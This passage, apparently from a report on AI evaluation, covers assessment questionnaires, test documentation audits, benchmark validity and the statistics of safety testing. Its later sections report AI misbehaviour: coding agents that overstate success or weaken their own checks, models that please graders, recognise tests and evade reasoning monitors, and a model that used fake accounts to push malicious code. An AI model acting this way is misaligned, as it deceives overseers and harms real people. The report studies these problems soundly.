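The organisations' interests could also affect their verdicts. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws on children's use of AI, and the Future of Life Institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies. Arena may have more to lose from offending developers, and the two non-profits may have more to gain from finding problems, though none of this shows that any rating is biased. If Arena criticises a major customer's model, or Common Sense Media praises a chatbot's safeguards, that verdict deserves some extra weight.

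## Interviews and prototypes with professional evaluators

Public ratings such as Arena and Common Sense Media reviews cover products that many people use. But auditors, public buyers, compliance staff and clinicians often have to judge a system that only their own organisation runs, such as a housing agency's allocation software, or a small AI tool inside a much larger piece of software. Researchers and governments have made questionnaires, test kits, interview guides and fact sheets for these professionals, but have seldom tested these materials with their intended users.

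### Questionnaires and test kits

The best-known questionnaire is ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. According to AI4Europe's *ALTAI Assessment Tool*, an EU expert group turned its seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability, into a detailed list of questions after a six-month trial. A team at University College Cork then built a prototype website where an organisation can answer the questions and save the results. The website recommends answering them as a team with expertise in each of the seven requirements.

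ALTAI is for organisations assessing systems they are still developing. If nobody in the team can answer a question, that is a useful warning. But a buyer who reads in the completed list that the team has tested for bias doesn't see the test itself. ALTAI also predates the EU's AI Act, so a completed list doesn't show that a system meets the Act's requirements.

Singapore's AI Verify runs standardised tests on an AI system and compares the results with internationally recognised principles. Someone else with the same access could repeat these tests, which isn't possible with questionnaire answers.

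The Dutch interior ministry looked for a tool that would do both jobs and produce reports that people and computers can read. Its comparison, *Research of tools for Transparency of Algorithmic Decision making*, lists AI Verify first among the candidates to investigate further. The table shows some of the others.

| Tool | Runs tests? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian version of ALTAI | No, records answers | Nothing checks the answers |
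| VerifyML | Yes, and writes a summary of the model | Nobody seemed to have updated the code for two years |
| IBM's AI Fairness 360 | Yes, extensively | Users need to program in Python or R |
| Holistic AI | Yes | The website suggested that it produces reports, but the public code didn't seem to |

The comparison is undated, so some of these drawbacks may no longer apply. But a compliance officer could easily use only one tool in the table without a programmer, and that tool runs no tests.

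### A prototype for outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the idea of assurance from accounting. An audit checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, while assurance also examines how the company produces them. For an AI system, assurance covers how an organisation decided to build it, tested it and monitored it, as well as the results. The researchers want outsiders to do this because an organisation that assesses itself has a conflict of interest.

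They set five requirements for such a process:

- It examines both how people built the system and what came of it.
- It covers every stage, from the first idea to monitoring after launch, and everyone involved.
- It gives assessors clear instructions.
- It leads to specific recommendations.
- It comes with evidence that it is usable and effective. An earlier review found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had no such evidence.

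The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix shows how involved leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities are at each stage, so the assessor knows whom to ask about what. An interview guide supplies the questions, and the assessor also collects data, code and documents. A maturity matrix then grades each aspect of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the process and once for the outcome. For example, on whether a system fits into existing work, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect. The description of the next level up serves as a recommendation.

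The last part is a report template with four possible overall verdicts, one of which is that the assessor had too little access to judge.

Two of the researchers tried the prototype on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They first interviewed four employees of a private firm about its tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. They then interviewed seven people, including three end users, at a public agency whose tool for allocating housing assistance was still in testing. They used the first pilot to design the maturity matrix and fill gaps in the interview guide, so only the second pilot tested something close to the finished version.

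The interviews revealed problems that testing either model would have missed. A leader at the firm said the tagging tool came from the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model would affect people and had no way of finding out. That project had also gone through three teams, and one interviewee struggled to remember the early stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can have only one assessment should have it early.

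The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation for either system, which was the largest gap in the pilots. They therefore couldn't try out the grading of outcomes, which is half of their method. An assessor in this position would presumably have to report inadequate access on the researchers' own scale. They acknowledge this and note that outsiders rarely get such material unless a law requires it. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing.

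Six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit then heard a ten-minute presentation of the prototype. Most thought it comprehensive and easy to learn, though none had used it. One found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, which would include most chatbots. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The accounting firm PwC sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research. PwC sells assurance, so it may gain if organisations come to want such assessments.

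### What a small sample can show

Interviews with 17 people can establish that a problem exists, because even one end user who can't find out what a model does to people shows that this happens. How likely interviews are to reveal a problem depends on how common it is. If one user in five has a particular difficulty, a random group of six will include at least one user who has it 74% of the time, and a group of 11 will do so 91% of the time. For a difficulty that affects one user in 20, the figures are 26% and 43%.

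If none of the six experts mentioned a problem, that is only weak evidence that few experts foresee it. Even if the six had been chosen at random, as many as 39% of all such experts might foresee a problem that none of the six did (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). They were not a random sample, because the researchers found them through professional contacts and referrals.

The pilots also had no comparison group. A leader willing to admit why a project began might have told any outsider who asked, even without a responsibility matrix. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and propose a longer study comparing teams that use the framework with teams that don't.

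A larger sample doesn't help much if it contains the wrong people. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up requirements for auditing robustness. A system is robust if it still behaves acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, for example if image-recognition software still works in fog. They derived 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 people to rate them, and added one more in response to comments.

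One requirement is that tools and documents should be accessible to their intended audience. An auditor should check that the tools are easy to use, that charts have clear labels, and that documents suit their readers' knowledge and language. Non-technical readers should get a clear summary, and specialists should be able to reach the detail behind it. A related requirement is that a simpler display must not hide important problems or limitations. ImpactBench's sample label, which has its caveat in the caption underneath, would be a good test case for this requirement.

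In the survey, 81% of respondents agreed with the accessibility requirement. The researchers invited 1,720 people they found on LinkedIn and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 143 replied, and the researchers kept 128 of the responses. The sample wasn't random, so the usual margin of error for 128 people, about seven percentage points, doesn't apply. Of the 128, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Their views are a weak guide to what an experienced compliance officer who can't program would find accessible.

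Respondents' agreement was high for all 43 requirements, ranging from 72% to 88%, perhaps because each sounds sensible on its own. Asking them which five they would keep on a small budget would have revealed more about their priorities. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether audits that meet the requirements work better.

### Scores as answers to an auditor's questions

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free browser-based tool that lets people test a language model's answers without programming. The paper starts from questions that non-technical auditors ask, and the tool's main displays roughly correspond to them.

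| Auditor's question | What the tool shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this output factually grounded?" | Faithfulness: the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved documents support | Whether the documents are right |
| "Can I trust this specific claim?" | Words coloured from green to red by the probability the model gave them | Whether a probable word is true |
| "Is the evaluation methodology itself reliable?" | Scores from several LLM judges, and how much they differ | Mistakes that all the judges share |

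In one of the paper's imagined examples, a compliance officer at a healthcare organisation has to certify that a chatbot doesn't invent medical information when it advises patients how urgently they need care. She uploads a spreadsheet of patients' questions and the chatbot's replies. The tool splits each reply into claims and checks them against the clinical protocol the chatbot used. She can see which sentences lack support and export the results for her compliance report.

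This is much closer to her question than a general benchmark score would be, but a high faithfulness score doesn't mean the advice is safe. A reply that accurately repeats an outdated protocol would score 100%. A reply that leaves out the instruction to go to hospital could also score 100%, because the score counts only the claims the chatbot made.

The scores are also easy to misread. In another example, Lucas and colleagues say a faithfulness score of 0.6 means that three of five claims are unsupported, but by their own definition it means that three are supported and two are not. If the tool's designers can make this mistake, a compliance officer in a hurry can too. Displaying "3 of 5 claims supported" would prevent it.

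She might also overlook a privacy risk. The tool stores the spreadsheet on the organisation's own server, but it calculates faithfulness by sending text to an outside company's language model. The tool can remove names and other identifying details first, but she has to know to choose that setting.

Lucas and colleagues checked that the tool's simpler scores match those of established software almost exactly. This shows that the tool calculates these scores correctly, but not that it helps anyone judge a chatbot better. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested it with compliance officers or experts in other fields. Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that the coloured words help, since people who saw similar shading answered medical questions no more accurately.

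### Fact sheets for clinical AI

For a short time, American regulation gave health professionals a standard source of information about AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to come with 31 facts about that tool since January 2025. These include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks.

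HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to open a plain-language description from within the software. The description also had to list uses the tool was not designed for. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to show them this information. According to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, organisations could also use the information to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

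A good sheet describes the training data, so it might have led the hospital manager who bought the melanoma software to ask about its accuracy on dark skin before signing.

On October 26, 2026, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5, which ends the requirement on December 28. It also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists its general aims as reducing the burden on developers and promoting innovation. ONC had first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removed 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). Although it was much milder overall than the proposal, it still dropped the fact sheets.

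ONC's main argument against the sheets was that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*. A large majority of public commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the sheets' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

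The commenters have a point. A hospital may need only one careful reading before it buys a sepsis alert, and a nurse on a night shift has little reason to repeat it, so how often clinicians open a sheet is a poor measure of its value. But the commenters' claim still needs evidence, because a purchasing committee can file a document without reading it. There seems to be no published study of how well clinicians or committees understand the sheets, or of whether the sheets help them choose better tools. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by giving committees the sheets for two sepsis alerts, one of them unsuited to the hospital's patients, and counting how many committees choose the suitable one.

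ONC also argues that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the 31 facts, though a small hospital may have less power to insist than a large one.

### Five obstacles

Jargon is a problem even when an interviewer is there to explain it. An end user at the housing agency found the framework so far from their usual way of thinking that they told Kim and colleagues, "I don't know if I was helpful". The same person doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. Everyday words cause trouble too. "Harm", for example, can mean different things in finance and healthcare. Rewording questions for each interviewee helps, but it makes assessments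 harder to compare.

Thorough assessment also takes a lot of time. The two pilots required 11 interviews of one to two hours each, before anyone had analysed a document. Participants suggested using the full process only for high-risk systems, asking people less about stages they barely know, and replacing some interviews with emails. These are sensible ways to save time, but an assessor might not have learned by email that nobody had asked for the tagging tool. Owotogbe and colleagues' requirements usefully state that an auditor who runs fewer tests for lack of time or money should draw a narrower conclusion.

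Lack of access limits even an assessor with plenty of time. Someone who can only send a system inputs and read its outputs can't inspect the model's inner workings, its training data or the developer's own test results. Some AI laboratories now let outside evaluators work inside the company, but a hospital buyer can't expect that. Many products also depend on another company's model, which the seller may be unable to inspect either. This gap led Owotogbe and colleagues to add their 44th requirement, under which auditors identify such outside components and state how far limited access to them weakens the conclusion.

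Even accurate results may not give people the information they need for a decision. The end user at the housing agency wanted to know what would happen to applicants, which they couldn't have learned from a model's accuracy on past cases. A sepsis alert may perform differently at a hospital with older patients than at the hospital where its developer tested it. The practitioners who reviewed HAAC's reports similarly couldn't interpret a count of failures without knowing how many attempts were made.

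Professionals often can't verify what a developer tells them, and this is the hardest obstacle. ALTAI and the American fact sheets both rely on the developer's own account. Adding questions or using plainer language won't help professionals tell a false statement about training data from a true one. Once the system is in use, however, organisations can compare the developer's promises with their own records. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts their staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes.

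A pilot scheme run by Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, shows how much people can learn from such records. AI systems in the scheme help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and their vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the approval rate to 84%, reversing more than half of the decisions not to approve. A fact sheet written before the launch could not have included this reversal rate. The public learned of the scheme's problems partly because a campaign group sued for the records.

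## Audits of published test results

A buyer who can't get a vendor's internal records can still look up published test results, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester obtained it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta. The model scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The testers had used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers. Someone who saw only one of the scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

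### A common format

Every Eval Ever is a standard format for test results, with a public database that anyone can add to. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, which settings they used, and how to read the score. For example, a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test where lower is better, but poor on most programming tests. Contributors can leave unknown settings blank, and the database keeps conflicting results side by side. By May 2026, it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

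Some records also contain the model's answer to each question, which helps explain why scores disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 published benchmarks on three models and compared the scores answer by answer. On one benchmark, a model called Pythia had officially scored zero because its recorded answers were empty, but in the rerun it did answer, though badly. On another, the same instructions had selected different questions because the order of the data had changed.

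Few readers can investigate like this, so most have to rely on what the testers wrote down. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the database's results at up to $370,000, not counting tests of agents, which are more expensive.

### From a headline score to a single test

Evaluation Cards, a website launched in June 2026, shows how fully published AI test results are documented. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a community of more than 500 people working on AI evaluation. EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* explains that the site combines results from Every Eval Ever with Auto-BenchmarkCards, software-generated descriptions of what each benchmark measures and where it falls short, and runs no tests itself. It also links benchmarks to IBM's catalogue of AI risks.

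Every score on the site sits at the end of a five-level path:

1. A family of related benchmarks.
2. A composite, which groups several benchmarks.
3. A single benchmark.
4. A split, such as one subject or language.
5. A metric, the rule for scoring.

Suppose a reader finds that OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 63.4 out of 100 in HELM, a family of tests from Stanford University. She can trace this figure to HELM Capabilities, which averages scores from five benchmarks. One of these is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which GPT-4o got 71.3% of questions right after writing out its reasoning. The record doesn't specify which split of the dataset was used.

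The 71.3% is a better measure of how well GPT-4o answers exam questions than the average, which also includes tests of other skills, such as following instructions. The record shows that Stanford tested the November 2024 version of the model, but it lists the service that ran the model and the version of the test harness as "unknown", so a reader couldn't repeat the test exactly.

### What the audit found

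The EvalEval Coalition used the site to audit 635 benchmarks with four checks, which it calls signals. According to the coalition's *Quickstart*, the collection contains 5,816 models and 101,955 results, though the coalition has also published a count of 101,843 results.

| Signal | What it checks | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test | 96.5% of results lacked at least one |
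| Completeness | How many of 28 fields, mostly describing the benchmark, contain information | The median benchmark had 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the model's developer or somebody else reported the score | Only one party had reported 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% of groups with scores from several organisations did |

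For most tests, the June audit required only two settings, temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. Records of agent tests also had to include the agent's plan and limits, and none did. For 180 model and benchmark pairs, the coalition had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' records contained neither of the two basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

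In a separate audit with similar findings, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% didn't report how the researchers had controlled randomness.

The median completeness score of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, is low mainly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an Auto-BenchmarkCard. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%. A benchmark without a card could therefore appear almost undocumented even if its creators had documented it thoroughly in a paper.

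The comparability figure covers very few results. About 900 model and benchmark pairs had more than one reporter, but only 181 combinations of model, benchmark and metric had scores from several organisations. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than the threshold. Disagreement seems common where it can be checked, but the 181 combinations are less than 0.4% of those in the audit, and models that several organisations test are probably not typical.

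Some of the disagreements are large. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. These scores put the model's error rate anywhere from about 15% to about 1%.

Other disagreements may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same whatever the size of the test. With 30 questions, two extra right answers raise a score by 6.7 points, which is enough for a warning. With 10,000 questions, a four-point gap would amount to 400 answers and bring no warning, although it could easily change which of two models ranks first.

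### Errors in the audit

Before comparing scores, the coalition's software has to match different spellings of the same name, such as "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" for one benchmark. The coalition checked 200 names of each kind by hand, and the software had correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 77.4% of benchmark names and 86.7% of metric names. If these errors were independent and equally likely for every result, about 66% of results would have all three names right. The true share could well be higher, since the most common names may be the easiest to match.

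If the software wrongly treats two benchmarks as one, it may report a disagreement that doesn't exist, and if it treats one benchmark as two, it may miss that a second organisation has tested the same model. The coalition cites a case in which Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

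A blank can also have several causes. The developer may have deliberately left the detail out, the leaderboard may have no column for it (temperature, for example), or the software may have missed a setting that the developer did publish. The *Quickstart*, however, treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made".

The site has changed since June. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, an undated later version of the home page, reports that 78% of 134,652 results omit at least one item needed to repeat the test. This doesn't show that testers have become more open, because the collection has grown and the site now checks disclosure differently. According to EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, it checks up to eight items, including the harness and its version, but skips those that don't apply and counts an item as disclosed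 if any one of several details is given. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* still says that only about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation, so an official who relied on the guide would quote an outdated figure.

### The simplified view

Evaluation Cards shows the same records in two ways. Researcher View lists how many results a model has on each benchmark, their average and range, and the settings used for each result. Summary View, meant for policymakers and other non-researchers, replaces most of this with plain sentences. For example, it replaces a list of missing settings with a statement that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

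Summary View also gives a single score for each benchmark, the median of all reported results, and ranks the model against others. The median can hide the disagreements that the site was built to reveal. If the two Llama 3.2 scores were the only ones, readers would see a median of about 41%, which neither organisation had reported. Combining scores this way is also hard to reconcile with the promise in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* never to merge developers' and outsiders' results silently.

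The explanation of completeness is a more serious problem. The formula for this signal counts how many fields contain information, but EvalEval Coalition's *A Guide for Everyone* tells readers that the signal shows whether testers covered "the things that matter", including safety and fairness. The guide for policymakers similarly says it shows whether anyone evaluated the relevant risks. A mathematics benchmark with a full description would score highly even if nobody had tested the model for safety, so a parent who followed the guide could mistake thorough documentation for evidence that a chatbot is safe.

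Policymakers can instead look up which categories of test a model has taken. That is a better way to answer the question, but a language model assigned the categories using only the benchmarks' names. People then inspected the list and changed 17 entries.

Nobody seems to have tested whether Summary View helps non-researchers judge AI systems more accurately. The coalition interviewed 10 or 12 people (it gives both numbers), all of whom worked in AI evaluation or policy and came from the researchers' own networks. They were generally positive, and one said the site saved a great deal of time. A more systematic usability study is still to come, and it could measure how many policy staff can correctly tell from Summary View whether an outsider has tested a particular model for safety. That would also show how many people the description of completeness misleads.

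### Whether a test measures what its name says

Complete documentation lets someone repeat a test, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the concept it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of how well models solve such problems, but weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data.

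The choice of questions can also limit what a test measures. Some benchmarks reuse questions from exams that don't allow calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the other papers get little help in telling whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

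The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two of the experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

Arguments for a test's validity can be wrong. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) present a way to check them. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, their rankings of the models should be similar, and closer to each other than to the ranking from a reasoning test.

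Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked AI systems quite differently. Rankings from benchmarks of an ability such as knowledge or reasoning often matched those from benchmarks of other abilities as closely as those from benchmarks of the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks agreed more when they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a subject.

The most worrying result for a buyer concerns BBQ, a bias test made up of questions about people from different social groups. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Perhaps a model that understands a passage better gets more answers right, whether or not it is less biased. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

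If a hospital is choosing software to screen job applicants, a high BBQ score is weak evidence that the software will treat them fairly, even if the developer has published every setting. BBQ could still be valid, because "bias" covers many things and two good tests might measure different ones. The other bias tests could also be the faulty ones, since hardly any benchmark has been checked this way.

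## How far behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

A test can measure exactly what it is named for, and have the documentation that most tests lack, but still give a wrong idea of how a product will treat its users next month. The tester saw only a limited number of answers, and a judge may have misread some of them. The finished app may also work differently from the model in the test, and the model may have detected that it was being tested. Every grade or label based on the results inherits these errors, which lower the maximum accuracy a reader can reach under the lens model.

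### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 300 questions about drug doses and every answer is right. The chatbot may still get some doses wrong. If it fails a share p of such questions, the chance that n independent questions reveal no failure is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

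highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

From about 30 trials upwards, this is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 393,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These limits are worst cases, and a chatbot with 300 right answers may well fail far less than 1% of the time. But if five million users each ask it one such question a month, it could give nearly 50,000 wrong doses a month without contradicting the test. To show that the number is below 50, testers would need about 300,000 answers without an error, and few could afford to have people grade that many.

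The calculation also assumes independent trials. A model that passes all six of ImpactBench's conversations for a metric could still fail up to 39% of the time. If the teenage and adult versions of each situation always produced the same result, the six conversations would count as only three independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to 63%.

### What a fallible judge does to a score

Suppose an LLM judge is right 90% of the time, both when an answer deserves to pass and when it deserves to fail. It then passes 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones:

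reported pass rate = 0.9 × true pass rate + 0.1 × (1 − true pass rate)

If a judge misgrades 10% of passes and 10% of failures, a model with a true pass rate of 95% scores 86%, and one with a true pass rate of 85% scores 78%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from ten percentage points to eight. A tester who has measured the judge's error rates against human graders can correct for these errors by subtracting 0.1 from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.8.

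The failure rate is harder to estimate when failures are rare. If a chatbot fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations, the same judge catches 90 of the failures but also flags 990 harmless conversations. The estimated failure rate is then 10.8% instead of 1%, and 11 of every 12 flagged conversations are false alarms.

A judge that favours one model can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers from both models, but also passes 10% of model A's bad answers and 30% of model B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. If A's true pass rate is 85% and B's is 83%, the reported rates are 78.0% for A and 79.8% for B. Testing with more questions would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

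Testers rely heavily on LLM judges. In *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, Helmer, Stein and colleagues searched in April 2025 for trustworthiness metrics suited to monitoring language models and kept 43, at least 19 of which use an LLM judge. They found the judge-based metrics flexible and effective, but weak on consistency and reproducibility and very sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions.

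ImpactBench's results from 2026 suggest that judges' errors also vary with the subject, so no single correction can fix all the grades. Its judge agreed with outside experts 83.3% of the time. If that rate held for every subject, the judge would wrongly pass about one failure in six, and no score could fall much below 17%. But every model scored zero on the metrics about intruding on a user's planning.

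There is also evidence that models learn to please graders. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the safety laboratory Apollo Research, cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions during reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the judge in a test shares the preferences of the grader used in training, a model could score better without serving its users better.

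### A different setting

A chatbot might fail in 0.1% of short homework chats and in 10% of long conversations with a distressed teenager. If one conversation in 20 is of the second kind, the chatbot's overall failure rate in use is about 0.6%. A tester who tries only short chats will find a rate of 0.1%, and one who tries equal numbers of both will find about 5%. The parent of a distressed teenager needs to know the 10% rate, but can't learn it from any of these figures.

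Real use differs from test conditions in several ways at once. HumaneBench's results show how much a model's instructions can change its behaviour, and Common Sense Media's tests show that the length of a conversation and an account's history also affect it. A developer can also replace the underlying model overnight, and the old score then applies only to the previous version.

Training for good behaviour doesn't necessarily carry over from one setting to another. Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), an Anthropic experiment on older models, training a model directly on cases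 like those in a test improved its result on that test but not in separate audits. Training on broader material, such as advising people about ethical dilemmas, worked better. A high score is therefore stronger evidence if the developer did not train the model on anything resembling the test.

Records of real use also vary with the setting. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied about 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. An LLM judge looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert.

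| Severe misbehaviour | Public collection of sessions | Sessions at Transluce, Zhang's own laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened checks on its work | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstated its success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The same measurement gave very different results for two groups of users, who may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised the agents differently. Zhang warns that the data can't be used to rank models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A company that read only the public figure, or only Transluce's, would have a poor idea of what to expect from its own agents.

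Few published studies seem to compare a model's test scores with logs of the same model in use. Even the results of other tests aren't always predictable from test scores. Zhang links to a note in which Apollo Research reports that its "precursor" tests had limited power to predict the results of its fuller tests for scheming (a model secretly working against its developers' intentions).

### Models that recognise a test

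Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test less informative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. It will misbehave in 0.2% of test tasks, so 1,000 test tasks will reveal about two failures instead of 20. Running 100,000 would measure the 0.2% rate very precisely but would not give a better estimate of the 2% rate in ordinary use.

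In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor. But the model's system card, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it that month, also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The workplace task scores can't show whether the model's conduct improved or it became better at spotting simulations.

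Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

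Nine in 43 is 21%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 36%. That range applies only to this test, because most customers don't ask a model to solve hacking challenges with its safeguards off.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. If they believed what they were told, they may have taken risks they would not have taken for a customer.

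Controlled research supports the concern that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Apollo Research reports that its joint experiments with OpenAI showed how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It adds that some misbehaviour confined to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

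A serious failure in a realistic test still proves that a model can fail in that way. A test that finds no failure is weaker evidence that the model will behave well in use. Testers don't know how much weaker, because they can't count the tests that the model recognised as tests without showing it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One response is to let outsiders examine what the public can't see. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. Its previous report had called the risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, then reviewed the argument.

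In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about the next, more capable model.

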